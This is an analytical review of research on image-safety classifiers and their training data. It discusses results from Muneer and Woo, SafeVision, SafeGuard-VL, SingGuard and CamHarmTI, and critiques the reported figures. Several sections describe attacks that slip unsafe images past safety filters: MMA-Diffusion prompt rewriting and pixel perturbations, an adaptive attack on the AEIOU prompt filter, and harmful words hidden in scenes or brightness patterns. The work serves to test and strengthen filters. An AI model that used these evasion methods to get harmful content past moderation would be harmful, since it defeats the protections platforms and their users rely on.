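Muneer and Woo (2025), two researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, put deliberately altered images into a training set more than a year before Mistral announced Shieldstral. Their paper, *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, describes a million prompt-image pairs. Half are safe and half unsafe, and 20,000 of the unsafe pairs contain changes meant to get past safety filters.

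The classifier works alongside an image generator. It judges the user's prompt and the resulting picture together, whereas most generators check the two separately, if at all. It doesn't take a policy as input, so its training data alone determine what it treats as unsafe. It also needs a prompt, which most uploaded photographs don't have.

### The pairs

| Label | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion images with their users' prompts | 400,000 |
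| Safe | COCO photographs with captions | 100,000 |
| Unsafe | Images from SDXL Turbo | 300,000 |
| Unsafe | Images from SDXL Lightning | 180,000 |
| Unsafe | Pairs with adversarial changes | 20,000 |

SDXL Turbo and SDXL Lightning are fast versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. To make the Lightning pairs, Muneer and Woo selected words from a list of 1,599 offensive entries on subjects such as sex, race, religion and disability. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, turn the words into an image description. SDXL Lightning then generated an image from the description with its filters switched off. For the Turbo pairs, they used offensive sentences collected from the web.

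Each pair apparently got its label from its source, since Muneer and Woo don't mention anyone checking the pictures. Some harmless pictures were therefore probably labeled unsafe. An insult about someone's intelligence is offensive as text, but an image generator might turn it into a picture of an ordinary man at a desk.

For the last 20,000 pairs, Muneer and Woo used an attack from *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), which has two parts. One rewrites a prompt so that it avoids sensitive words but still produces an explicit picture. The other makes faint pixel changes so that a filter misses the explicit content. They label these pairs "Image/Text Only", which seems to mean that they altered only the image or only the text in each pair. They made all the changes before training began, unlike in worst-case training.

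### Joining text and image

CLIP first converts the prompt and the image into vectors. The classifier then combines them by cross-attention, which lets each part of the prompt draw information from the parts of the image most relevant to it. If $H_t$ holds the text vectors and $H_i$ the image vectors, one per row, the calculation is

$$Q=H_tW_Q,\qquad K=H_iW_K,\qquad V=H_iW_V,$$

$$O=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

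where $d$ is the length of the vectors and training sets the three matrices $W$. Each text vector produces a query (a row of $Q$), which the model compares with a key for every image vector (the rows of $K$). The softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values in $V$. Suppose there are only two image vectors, one for a knife and one for the sky, and the word "blade" has scaled similarities of 2 and 0 with them. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the output for "blade" comes mostly from the knife.

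The classifier adds the original text vectors $H_t$ back to $O$, normalises the sum and passes it to a linear layer for the verdict. The image contributes only through the attention step, while the prompt also has this direct route, so the model could rely heavily on the prompt's wording. Muneer and Woo do not report any test that removes the text or the image to measure how much each contributes.

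### The attack results

Muneer and Woo compared their classifier with Q16, MultiHeaded and the Stable Diffusion filter. Each cell below shows the ASR (%) for four tries, then for one, rounded to one decimal place.

| Attack | Q16 | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion filter | Muneer and Woo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts | 9.6 / 8.2 | 6.0 / 4.5 | 6.3 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 2.3 |
| Greedy | 3.2 / 1.2 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 1.1 |
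| Genetic | 1.6 / 0.6 | 3.4 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| QF-PGD | 2.2 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1.6 / 0.5 | 2.3 / 0.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 84.9 / 73.2 | 84.8 / 75.1 | 80.4 / 54.2 | 3.8 / 2.2 |

The main result is in the last row. What Muneer and Woo describe as a combined text-and-image attack has an ASR over four tries of 3.78 percent against their classifier and 80.4 to 84.9 percent against the older filters.

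Two of their own results look wrong. For the greedy and genetic attacks, four tries succeed less often than one. *MMA-Diffusion*, which introduced the metric, counts an attack as successful if at least one of the $N$ images generated from a prompt succeeds. If each image succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.02$ and $N=4$, that is 7.8 percent. Extra tries can't lower the rate when the first image is among the four. If the two columns came from separate sets of images, chance could explain the small gap for the genetic attack, but is unlikely to explain the fivefold gap for the greedy one unless there were very few prompts. Muneer and Woo describe the metric slightly differently, as covering four prompts in one attack. But requiring all four to succeed would make the four-try figure lower in every row, and it is higher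 in three. They may have swapped some numbers.

The figures for the older filters have a more serious problem. Before rounding, all 30 match results in *MMA-Diffusion* to the last digit, and those results come from an attack that changed only the prompt. That experiment used the three filters only to check whether the generated pictures were explicit. Q16's figure of 84.9 percent is therefore the share of prompts for which it recognised explicit content in at least one of four pictures. Muneer and Woo present it as nearly the opposite, the rate at which the attack got past Q16.

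*MMA-Diffusion* includes a test of the combined attack, with 60 altered images and human judges. The ASR over four tries was 85.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion filter, 29.1 percent for MultiHeaded and 20.0 percent for Q16. The attackers designed the pixel changes against the Stable Diffusion filter and only tested them on the other two. Muneer and Woo's 3.78 percent is still lower than all three, but the gap to Q16 is about 16 points instead of 81. Nobody has run the four classifiers on the same images.

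The other rows can't make up for this. In *MMA-Diffusion*, the judges found that the greedy, genetic and QF-PGD attacks produced an explicit picture for only 1.5 to 3.4 percent of the prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, the generator behind those figures. If Muneer and Woo's test pictures were similar, a filter that passed every image would also have had an ASR of only a few percent. They didn't use these attacks to make training pairs, so the results on them would otherwise have been the most informative.

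### Accuracy on ordinary prompts

Muneer and Woo also report results on prompts written by people. The false positive rates in the last column follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | 75.6 | 59.7 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 15 |
| Q16 | 70.8 | 49.1 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 30 |
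| Fine-tuned Q16 | 88.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 9 |
| MultiHeaded | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 4 |
| Muneer and Woo | 92.3 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 8 |

Their classifier's recall on unsafe examples was 14 percentage points higher than MultiHeaded's, but its false positive rate was about twice as high. Some of the gain in recall may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag images, whether safe or unsafe.

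The rows may also come from different tests. The older classifiers' figures match, to two digits, those in *Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 paper by Qu, Shen and others that tested them on 40 percent of a set of 800 labelled images. The published figures imply that 28 or 29 percent of the examples used to test each older classifier were unsafe, compared with about 33 percent for Muneer and Woo's. The difference is small enough to come from rounding or averaging, but it could also come from a different set of images.

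### Learning the source instead of the harm

Every unsafe picture in the training set, including those that Muneer and Woo altered, came from SDXL Turbo or SDXL Lightning, and none of the safe pictures did. A model could therefore label nearly every training image correctly by recognising the output of these two programs, without learning what makes a picture harmful. The prompts offer a similar shortcut, because the safe ones are photo captions and users' requests, while many of the unsafe ones read as if a language model wrote them.

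Muneer and Woo trained on 70 percent of the pairs and validated on the other 30 percent. That split can't expose the problem because the shortcut works just as well on both parts.

Neural networks pick up such differences easily. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained five kinds of network to tell which collection a photograph came from, and four exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Generated images can be even easier to trace to their source. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a small network that identifies the generator from patches of 64 by 64 pixels, with 98.9 percent accuracy on the DRAGON dataset. Patches that small often show too little of a scene to reveal its subject, so the network must be using traces of how the generator works.

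An older method did less well. *DRAGON* (2025), which introduced the dataset and its 25 generators, found that it was right only 62 percent of the time and often mistook Stable Diffusion XL for its Turbo or Lightning version. But that confusion wouldn't protect Muneer and Woo's classifier, because both of those versions carry the label "unsafe". The classifier would only have to tell them from photographs and from the Stable Diffusion images in DiffusionDB.

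File formats can also reveal an image's source. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors of generated images had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. Removing these differences from the training data raised two detectors' performance on images from other generators by more than 11 points. Such differences can also distort robustness tests. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression seemed to improve one detector, but about half of that improvement disappeared once all the images had the same format and quality.

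*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cautions that a network's success at telling collections apart may not reflect any difference in meaning. A safety classifier could likewise learn a trace unrelated to harm, do well on its own validation set, and then miss an unsafe photograph or flag a harmless picture from SDXL Turbo.

Nobody seems to have checked whether Muneer and Woo's classifier learned this shortcut. Its accuracy on human-written prompts is some evidence that it learned more than that. If one generator made both the safe and the unsafe pictures in that test, recognising the generator would not have helped. But Muneer and Woo don't specify how they made those pictures, and the classifier could also have used the prompts. A more direct check would be to generate pictures from harmless prompts with SDXL Turbo and SDXL Lightning and count how many the classifier flags.

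Other safety datasets have the same design. ViSU, which *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses for training, has 169,000 sets of examples, each with a safe COCO photograph and a generated unsafe counterpart. Matching the subjects stops a model from relying on the topic, but it can still infer the label from whether an image is a photograph or generated. *SafeR-CLIP* also tests on real unsafe images, which is a partial safeguard. Google's pipeline for ShieldGemma 2 largely avoids the problem in its synthetic images, because the same Imagen models produced both safe and unsafe ones. Muneer and Woo acknowledge that their safe examples should match the unsafe contexts more closely.

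### Did the 20,000 altered pairs help?

The altered pairs make up 4 percent of the unsafe half. Muneer and Woo report no version of the classifier trained without them, so the other 480,000 unsafe pairs may have produced most or all of the result. Comparing the classifier with the older filters can't settle this, because those filters had different designs and training data, and nobody retrained them on the new pairs.

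Even if the altered pairs did help, the benefit might be narrow, because the main test used the same family of attacks that supplied them. The training set also seems to contain no safe images with adversarial changes, so the classifier could have learned to label this kind of noise "unsafe". That would lower the ASR on MMA-Diffusion without making the classifier any better at recognizing unsafe content despite the noise. Measuring the FPR on harmless images with the same changes would show whether this happened.

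A filter called AEIOU provides the before-and-after comparison that is missing here, although it judges prompts, not images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, use the text encoder inside an image generator. The encoder contains many attention heads, small units that each extract different information from the prompt. For each head, the filter finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts:

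$$u=S_w^{-1}(\mu_m-\mu_b).$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_b$ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and $S_w$ measures how widely the outputs vary within each group. The filter projects each head's output for a new prompt onto $u$, averages the projections over all the heads, and blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

Wang, Chen and colleagues then had an attacker with a copy of the encoder and knowledge of the filter try to get 100 harmful requests through. An automatic classifier counted 31 successes. The researchers added 25 successful adversarial prompts to the training data and gave each a weight of 50, so that together they counted as much as 1,250 ordinary prompts. The main version of AEIOU trained on only 2,000 prompts. The adaptive attack then succeeded 7 times in 100. Human judges counted 28 successes before the change and 6 after.

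A fall from 31 to 7 out of 100 requests is too large to be chance. But the 25 prompts came from the same kind of attack, possibly aimed at some of the same requests, and the researchers don't report the retrained filter's false positive rate. Because the retraining put so much weight on so few examples, the filter may well have blocked more harmless prompts than before.

Adversarial training examples made very little difference to how well AEIOU caught known attacks that didn't target it. A version trained without them caught 99.1 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 99.9 percent for the standard version. If Muneer and Woo's classifier behaves similarly, most of its resistance to rewritten prompts would come from its ordinary unsafe pairs. The AEIOU results don't indicate whether the same is true for altered pixels, because AEIOU never takes the image as input. Wang, Chen and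 colleagues suggest adapting the method to CLIP's image encoder but leave that to future work.

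## Classifiers trained to explain verdicts and follow changing policies, 2025 and 2026

Muneer and Woo's classifier can't apply a new rule until someone trains it on new data. Several newer classifiers take the policy from the prompt instead, and many also give a reason for each verdict. Letting the policy change complicates adversarial retraining, because the labels on past mistakes are correct only for the policy used to assign them.

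In October 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago, the company Virtue AI and other institutions described SafeVision, one of these classifiers. They built it by fine-tuning the two- and eight-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5, an open VLM.

### The VisionHarm images

SafeVision's training images come from VisionHarm-T, a set of about 533,000 pictures from the web collection LAION-400M. The developers trained a small image classifier on unsafe pictures they had gathered by hand and used it to sort the web images into nine harm categories and a safe one. They then showed each picture to four VLMs with the definition of its category and kept it only if all four agreed that it belonged there.

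This gives fairly clean labels with little human work but, like SingGuard's agreement rule, it tends to discard the most difficult images.

The categories also vary widely in size. Sexual images make up 62 percent of the training set, while self-harm has 250 images and animal cruelty 369. The mix is different in the test set, where 47 percent of the 2,454 images show weapons, drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and only 15 images show self-harm.

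The developers assembled a harder test, VisionHarm-C, and labelled its images by hand. It has 2,863 images in 15 categories, and 2,213 of the images are AI-generated.

Each training image comes with six questions and answers. One supplies the full policy and asks for a verdict with a reason. Others are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and one leaves the correct category out of the policy to teach the model not to name categories missing from the policy. In a trial with 2,000 images, a model trained on the full-policy question alone reached 63 percent accuracy, and a model trained on all six reached 80 percent. The second model also saw six times as many examples, so the variety of questions may not explain the whole gain.

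### Training on SafeVision's own mistakes

After a first round of fine-tuning with LoRA, the developers run the model on separate validation images and have GPT-4o examine its mistakes. If a mistake involves content that the policy doesn't cover, GPT-4o updates the policy. SafeVision and three other VLMs then vote on whether each training image still fits its category. In round $e$, the votes have the weights

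$$\text{SafeVision: } w\sqrt{e},\qquad \text{each other model: } \frac{1-w\sqrt{e}}{3},$$

and an image stays if the models that accept it have enough weight between them. The developers then fine-tune again and repeat.

SafeVision's own vote therefore counts for more each round. Suppose $w$ is 0.25 and an image needs a total of 0.6 to stay. If the other three models recognise a violent picture and SafeVision doesn't, the picture scores 0.75 in round 1 and stays. In round 4 it scores 0.5, and the program deletes it. The procedure removes wrong labels, but it can also remove correctly labelled images because SafeVision misclassifies them.

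After three rounds, accuracy on a subset of the data was 80 percent when the developers updated both the model and the policy, 75 percent when they updated only the model, and 56 percent when they updated only the policy.

Two further steps follow. The developers first give the verdict more weight in the loss than the words of the explanation, which would otherwise outnumber it. They then collect SafeVision's remaining mistakes on the validation images and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example pairs a correct answer $y^+$ with the wrong answer $y^-$ that the model gave. The standard DPO loss is

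$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a setting. The loss falls as the correct answer gains probability relative to the wrong one.

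This step is adversarial retraining on unaltered images. *SafeVision* doesn't report how many mistakes the step used or how much it helped. If the model was about as accurate on the 5,988 validation images as on the test set, the step used roughly 480 mistakes.

The table shows how often the finished model and two others chose the right category, in percent.

| Test set | SafeVision 8B | GPT-4o | LlavaGuard 34B |
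|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T | 92.0 | 83.4 | 72.7 |
| VisionHarm-C | 91.3 | 75.8 | 54.5 |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 61.6 |
| LlavaGuard's test set | 79.5 | 65.8 | 68.8 |

On UnsafeBench, SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o shrinks to about one point. On VisionHarm-T, SafeVision was more accurate overall but passed about 11 percent of the harmful images as safe, compared with about 7 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also flagged many more harmless images.

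The developers conclude that their training procedure matters more than their dataset, but their results support this for only one of two models. InternVL2.5 2B reached 73 percent with the new procedure on LlavaGuard's data, and 63 percent with ordinary fine-tuning on VisionHarm-T. LlavaGuard 13B did better with VisionHarm-T, reaching 86 percent, compared with 74 percent with the new procedure. LlavaGuard had already been trained on its own dataset, so training on it again helped less. Both models exceeded 91 percent when trained on VisionHarm-T with the new procedure.

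### What the explanations are good for

SafeVision can return only a category, which takes about 0.07 seconds per image, or a category with a reason of up to 30 words, which takes about 0.3 seconds. GPT-4o rated the reasons for precision, brevity and consistency with the image, and gave them an average of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for its own.

These ratings don't show that a reason explains the verdict. SafeVision's standard format puts the category before the reason, and a VLM writes its answer one token at a time, so the reason can't have influenced the category. The reason can still help a reviewer work out what caused a false alarm. It doesn't help with harmful images that evade the classifier by being labeled "safe", because the prompt asks for a reason only when the verdict isn't "safe".

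SingGuard, Ant Group's classifier, can give an initial verdict, check the policy rule by rule, and then give a final answer that may override the first. According to *SingGuard*, supervised training can make the first verdict "sticky", so that the reasoning merely justifies it. After supervised training, the developers therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, and excluded the first token of each response from the update.

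To save time, SingGuard also has a mode that skips the reasoning if the first verdict is confident enough. An image that makes the model confidently wrong would then never reach the slower check. Reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, though. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that reasoning made the verdicts of a small text and image classifier easier to inspect but did not consistently raise F1.

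### New categories without new images

SafeVision suggests that an operator adding a category describe a few imaginary images in words and put these descriptions in the prompt with the correct answers. This doesn't require collecting harmful pictures or retraining the model.

They tested this on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. The larger SafeVision model did about as well as GPT-4o and the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, and much better than LlavaGuard. But SafeVision's training policy already covered most of these subjects, with alcohol, drugs and guns under one heading, bullying under hate, and fires under disasters, so gambling and cults are the clearest tests of whether it can follow an unfamiliar rule.

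The method's performance also depends on model size. The two-billion-parameter version tended to use its original categories even when the prompt defined others. The larger version did best with four written examples and got worse with many more.

### Noise, lower resolution and a red filter

SafeVision's developers also ran what they call an adversarial evaluation. They altered the VisionHarm-T test images in three ways and measured accuracy again.

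| Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0 |
| Random noise added | 91.6 |
| Resolution reduced to 90 percent | 90.3 |
| Red filter applied | 90.6 |

The largest drop, 1.7 points, corresponds to about 42 of the 2,454 images. This is reasonable evidence that SafeVision handles mild forms of the changes pictures undergo online. A reduction to 90 percent shrinks an image from 1,000 pixels wide to 900, which most viewers wouldn't notice.

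It is weak evidence of how the model would perform against someone determined to get an image through, because the developers applied the same change to every picture and did not use the model's responses to find a more damaging one. In the UnsafeBench robustness test, random noise also had almost no effect on classifiers that were defeated by optimised noise of the same size.

An evader could try all three alterations and keep whichever worked. The error rates for the three were 8.4, 9.7 and 9.4 percent, so accuracy against such an evader would range from 72.5 percent, if the model misclassified different images each time, to 90.3 percent, if it misclassified the same ones. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, since an image the model misclassifies in one version will often be misclassified in another, but it can't be determined from the published averages.

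The accuracy figures also combine harmful and harmless images, and they count it as an error when the classifier flags a violent picture but labels it "crime", so they can't be converted into an ASR.

### What happens when the policy changes

In March 2026, Piao and colleagues studied policy changes directly. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, consists of unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and edited safe versions of them. Gemini wrote five policies, and people labelled every image under each one. Policy 1 permits almost any expression, policy 3 resembles the rules of an ordinary platform, and policy 5 imitates the rules of a strict theocracy, forbidding even pictures of kissing.

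The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 in percent, except for policy 1, where every image is safe and the table gives accuracy instead.

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
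| Supervised, policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Reinforcement, policy 4 | 43 | 19 | 39 | 75 | 74 |
| Supervised, policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement, policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

Supervised training on policy 1 produced a model that labels every image safe. This is unsurprising, because "safe" was the correct answer to every image under policy 1. The results for policy 4 are more informative. Supervised training on that policy lowered the model's score on policy 5 by 12 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.

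After training on policy 5, the scores in the table fell by 7 points on policy 1 and 1 point on policy 2, and rose slightly on policies 3 and 4, although Piao and colleagues describe the losses as severe. All the published scores for policy 1 are multiples of 1/118, so the researchers apparently tested only 118 images, and a drop of 7 points is 8 images.

QwenGuard, the successor to LlavaGuard, provides stronger evidence because it started from the same Qwen model. The next table compares QwenGuard with the original model and with a version that Piao and colleagues trained on the same data by reinforcement learning. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

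| Model | LlavaGuard's test set | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard 7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard gained 27 points on the test that matches its training and lost 16 on SafeEditBench. LlavaGuard's data includes examples whose prompts permit a whole category, but these examples evidently didn't prepare the model for unfamiliar rules.

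Some of QwenGuard's loss of general ability comes from its rigid output format. When the researchers asked how many cars were approaching in a picture and offered three choices, it returned a safety assessment. The same rigidity affected its verdicts. It flagged an antique revolver in a museum-like display although the policy allowed historical exhibits.

### Learning to describe first, then to judge

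Piao and colleagues trained their own classifier, SafeGuard-VL, in two stages. In the first, it learned to describe about 100,000 unsafe web images without classifying them. Qwen wrote the training captions but usually left out the worst details, so a more permissive model added them. In the second, SafeGuard-VL judged images from LlavaGuard's training set under a stated policy, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts.

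On UnsafeBench, F1 rose from 41.7 to 67.0 after the first stage and to 72.2 after the second, while general ability fell by about 4 points. Without the restored details, F1 reached only 53.2 after the first stage.

The results on changing policies are weaker. The version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench, below the untrained model's 48.7. Training on edited image pairs raised the score to 49.4, but the researchers made those pairs by the same procedure as the benchmark. Reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage caused by supervised training, but it did not clearly improve the model's ability to follow an unfamiliar policy.

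Reinforcement learning also has a drawback for evading examples. The method here, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. Answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If three of four answers are correct, each correct one gets about 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that image.

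An image that reliably evades the classifier produces this situation. If the classifier gives the correct verdict 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has only about an 8 percent chance of containing a correct one. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, makes its largest corrections on confident mistakes. A developer might therefore need supervised training to get a classifier to recognise such images at all, and reinforcement learning afterwards to keep it responsive to the policy.

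### Relabelling stored examples

In one example from the SafeVision paper, the model classified a nude artwork under two instructions, one to treat nude art as adult content and the other to treat it as normal. SafeVision followed both, while GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 26B did not.

Suppose a platform bans all nudity, and someone gets a nude artwork past the classifier by adding faint noise. The platform stores the altered picture as "unsafe" and retrains on it. A year later, it decides to allow nude art. The correct label for the stored picture is now "safe", so the picture is no longer an example of evasion.

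If the platform keeps the old label and puts the new policy in the prompt, retraining will train the classifier against the new policy. It will also concentrate on the outdated examples, because their loss rises as the classifier gets better at following the new policy. If the classifier correctly gives "safe" a probability of 0.9, the outdated label "unsafe" produces a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for the right label.

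A stricter policy causes the reverse problem. Harmless lookalikes that the platform stored to prevent false alarms may break the new rules, and training on them would teach the classifier to let similar images through.

The platform should therefore store each example with the policy that applied to it and, where possible, the unaltered original. If a VLM does the relabelling, it should label the original, since the alteration may fool it too. The platform can keep the old example, because "unsafe" is still correct when the prompt contains the old policy. The old and relabelled versions can then serve the same purpose as LlavaGuard's policy exceptions. A classifier that takes no policy as input can't use both, so the platform has to discard the outdated label.

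SafeVision's filtering checks whether an image still fits its category after a policy update and drops it if it doesn't. It would therefore discard the nude artwork instead of keeping it as a safe example.

Ant Group automated the relabelling for SingGuard. Its program edits a rule by widening it, adding an exemption or requiring different evidence, and then determines the label again under the edited rule. Other models check that the rule and the label agree. In tests with changing rules, SingGuard was right 74 percent of the time when it reasoned through the policy, compared with 65 percent for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B.

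### Hard examples in other classifiers of 2026

SingGuard's developers disclose more than most developers about how they use difficult cases. When their labelling models agree that an image is unsafe but disagree about why, the developers send the image back for relabelling or use it as a starting point for new examples. They also create synthetic attacks that split a harmful request between an image and a text, each of which looks harmless alone. They focus reinforcement learning on new rules, cases close to an exemption, and risks that depend on image and text together.

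The two-billion-parameter version writes its own answers and is trained to match the larger model's probabilities at each token. This training corrects the kinds of mistakes the small model actually makes.

Mistral's developers tried to reduce the loss of generality that Piao and colleagues describe. They trained one copy of Shieldstral on public data and another on public data plus generated examples of fine policy distinctions. They then merged the weights of both copies with those of the general model, in proportions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. On a test of unfamiliar policies, the merged model had an F1 of 88.7 percent, compared with 84.4 for the second copy. It also recovered some of the accuracy that the second copy had lost on a standard benchmark. Merging needs no further training, so a developer could try it after each round of retraining. But both tests used only text, and *Shieldstral*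 doesn't report how merging affects performance on images. Mistral also fine-tuned only the language model and kept the image encoder frozen, so more training of this kind can't correct what the encoder misses.

The developers of Nemotron 3.5 identify pictures of documents as a weakness because they can resemble privacy-sensitive material, and plan to prioritize adding more examples of them. This retraining would use borderline images, as with ShieldGemma 2, rather than images altered to evade the classifier.

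## Retraining on hidden words and disguised content, December 2025 to April 2026

Two research groups in China have retrained VLMs on images that disguise a harmful message. Li, Zhou and colleagues published their experiment in December 2025, in a paper that also showed how rarely VLMs notice words hidden in a scene. Li, Ma and colleagues followed in April 2026 with *Making MLLMs Blind*.

Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used messages that people can read but models usually miss. On the hardest images, in which parts of a scene form a word, the two retrained models flagged 88 and 85 percent of the harmful examples. The first model named the hidden word in 89 percent of cases, but the second transcribed the message in only 9 percent. A classifier that flags an image without reading the message may have learned only to recognise the disguise, in which case it would also flag harmless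 hidden messages, such as a birthday greeting.

### CamHarmTI

CamHarmTI, the benchmark by Li, Zhou and colleagues, has more than 4,500 social media posts, with over 1,500 for each of three image types. Object words consist of objects, such as seashells or leaves, arranged to form letters. Scene words emerge from a whole composition, for example the hair, bodies and picnic mats of a family on a beach. Brightness words consist of slightly darker areas in an otherwise ordinary picture.

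Each image also includes a sentence with one word missing, and the hidden word completes it. The completed sentences contain hate speech, threats, bullying, support for terrorism or encouragement of suicide.

To check whether the disguise causes the failures, the researchers gave models the same text in black on a white background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read all of it and flagged 95 percent of the posts. When a scene word replaced the plain text, the model recognised the word in 0.5 percent of posts and flagged 31 percent of all posts.

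The model flagged many posts even though it had missed the word that made them harmful. The prompt warned that the text in the image might be harmful, which may have made the model more likely to flag posts, or the model may have guessed the missing word despite an instruction not to. In both cases, the share of flagged posts can rise without the model reading the hidden words, so word recognition is the better measure of what retraining changed.

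Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained the model on 500 posts of each type. They froze the language model and updated only the image encoder so that the model would learn to see the words, not pick up cues from the surrounding text. They repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives percentages before and after retraining.

| Hidden word | Qwen, word recognised | Qwen, post flagged | LLaVA, word recognised | LLaVA, post flagged |
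|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 70.44 → 97.75 | 76.61 → 96.63 | 54.12 → 82.42 | 51.03 → 65.93 |
| Scene | 0.51 → 89.33 | 30.85 → 87.64 | 2.06 → 68.13 | 27.32 → 56.04 |
| Brightness | 4.88 → 76.40 | 35.22 → 86.52 | 4.64 → 58.24 | 34.02 → 56.04 |

After retraining, LLaVA recognised the scene word in 68 percent of posts but flagged only 56 percent, so in at least 12 percent it read the word and still passed the post. The language model was frozen during retraining, so it learned nothing new about harm. LLaVA flagged only 62 percent of posts even when the text was plain black, so retraining the encoder brought it most of the way to that level.

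Judging by the published percentages, the tests before and after retraining used different numbers of posts. Qwen's scores all fit 389 posts per type before retraining and 178 after, and LLaVA's fit 194 and 91. The researchers probably removed the posts they had trained on, though they don't describe the split. A score of 89 percent on 178 posts has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 0.5 percent.

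### What the CamHarmTI test leaves out

Before testing a model, Li, Zhou and colleagues gave it each post's sentence as text, once complete and once without the hidden word. They kept the post only if the model judged the complete sentence a violation and the incomplete one acceptable. This keeps disagreements about policy out of the results, but it also means every post in the test is harmful. Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports a false positive rate. The researchers did run MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, and found little change in overall ability.

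The researchers did not reserve any type of image for testing only. The retraining set included 500 brightness images, so the rise from 5 to 76 percent was on a type the retrained models had already seen. The researchers describe brightness words as a test of patterns that models have not met in training, but that was true only of the original models.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the same hidden words occur in both training and test posts. If the posts draw on a short list of harmful words, the encoder may have learned to recognise those words in disguise rather than to read any hidden word, which would be harder and more useful.

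### Why examples in the prompt did not help

Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried adding a few solved examples to the prompt, which takes far less work than retraining. With three examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's recognition of scene words went from 0.56 to 0.57 percent, and the share of these posts it flagged fell from 11 to 3 percent.

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Gemma 3 27B had the same six scores with the examples as without them, to two decimal places. Three examples would normally change at least a few answers. The examples may never have reached these two models, or the table may repeat the old scores, so only the Qwen result is of much use.

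Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a reason why prompting fails on such images. Let $z^*$ be the visual information a task requires and $\tilde z$ the part that the language model can still recover from its input. Then

$$\lVert z^*-\tilde z\rVert\le\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's error and $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ the information lost in the connector. This inequality only sets an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't prove that a model must fail. Their stronger argument is the familiar one that no reasoning can separate pictures that reach the language model as identical vectors.

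Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised scene words no better than the 7B version. Most of the larger model's extra parameters are in the language model, so this result also suggests that the encoder limits recognition.

Li, Zhou and colleagues divided the encoder's layers into early, middle and late groups and retrained one group at a time to find where the problem lies. Retraining only the early layers worked almost as well as retraining the whole encoder, and much better than retraining the middle or late layers. LLaVA showed the same pattern. The choice of layers hardly mattered for object words, probably because the original encoder already recognized most of them.

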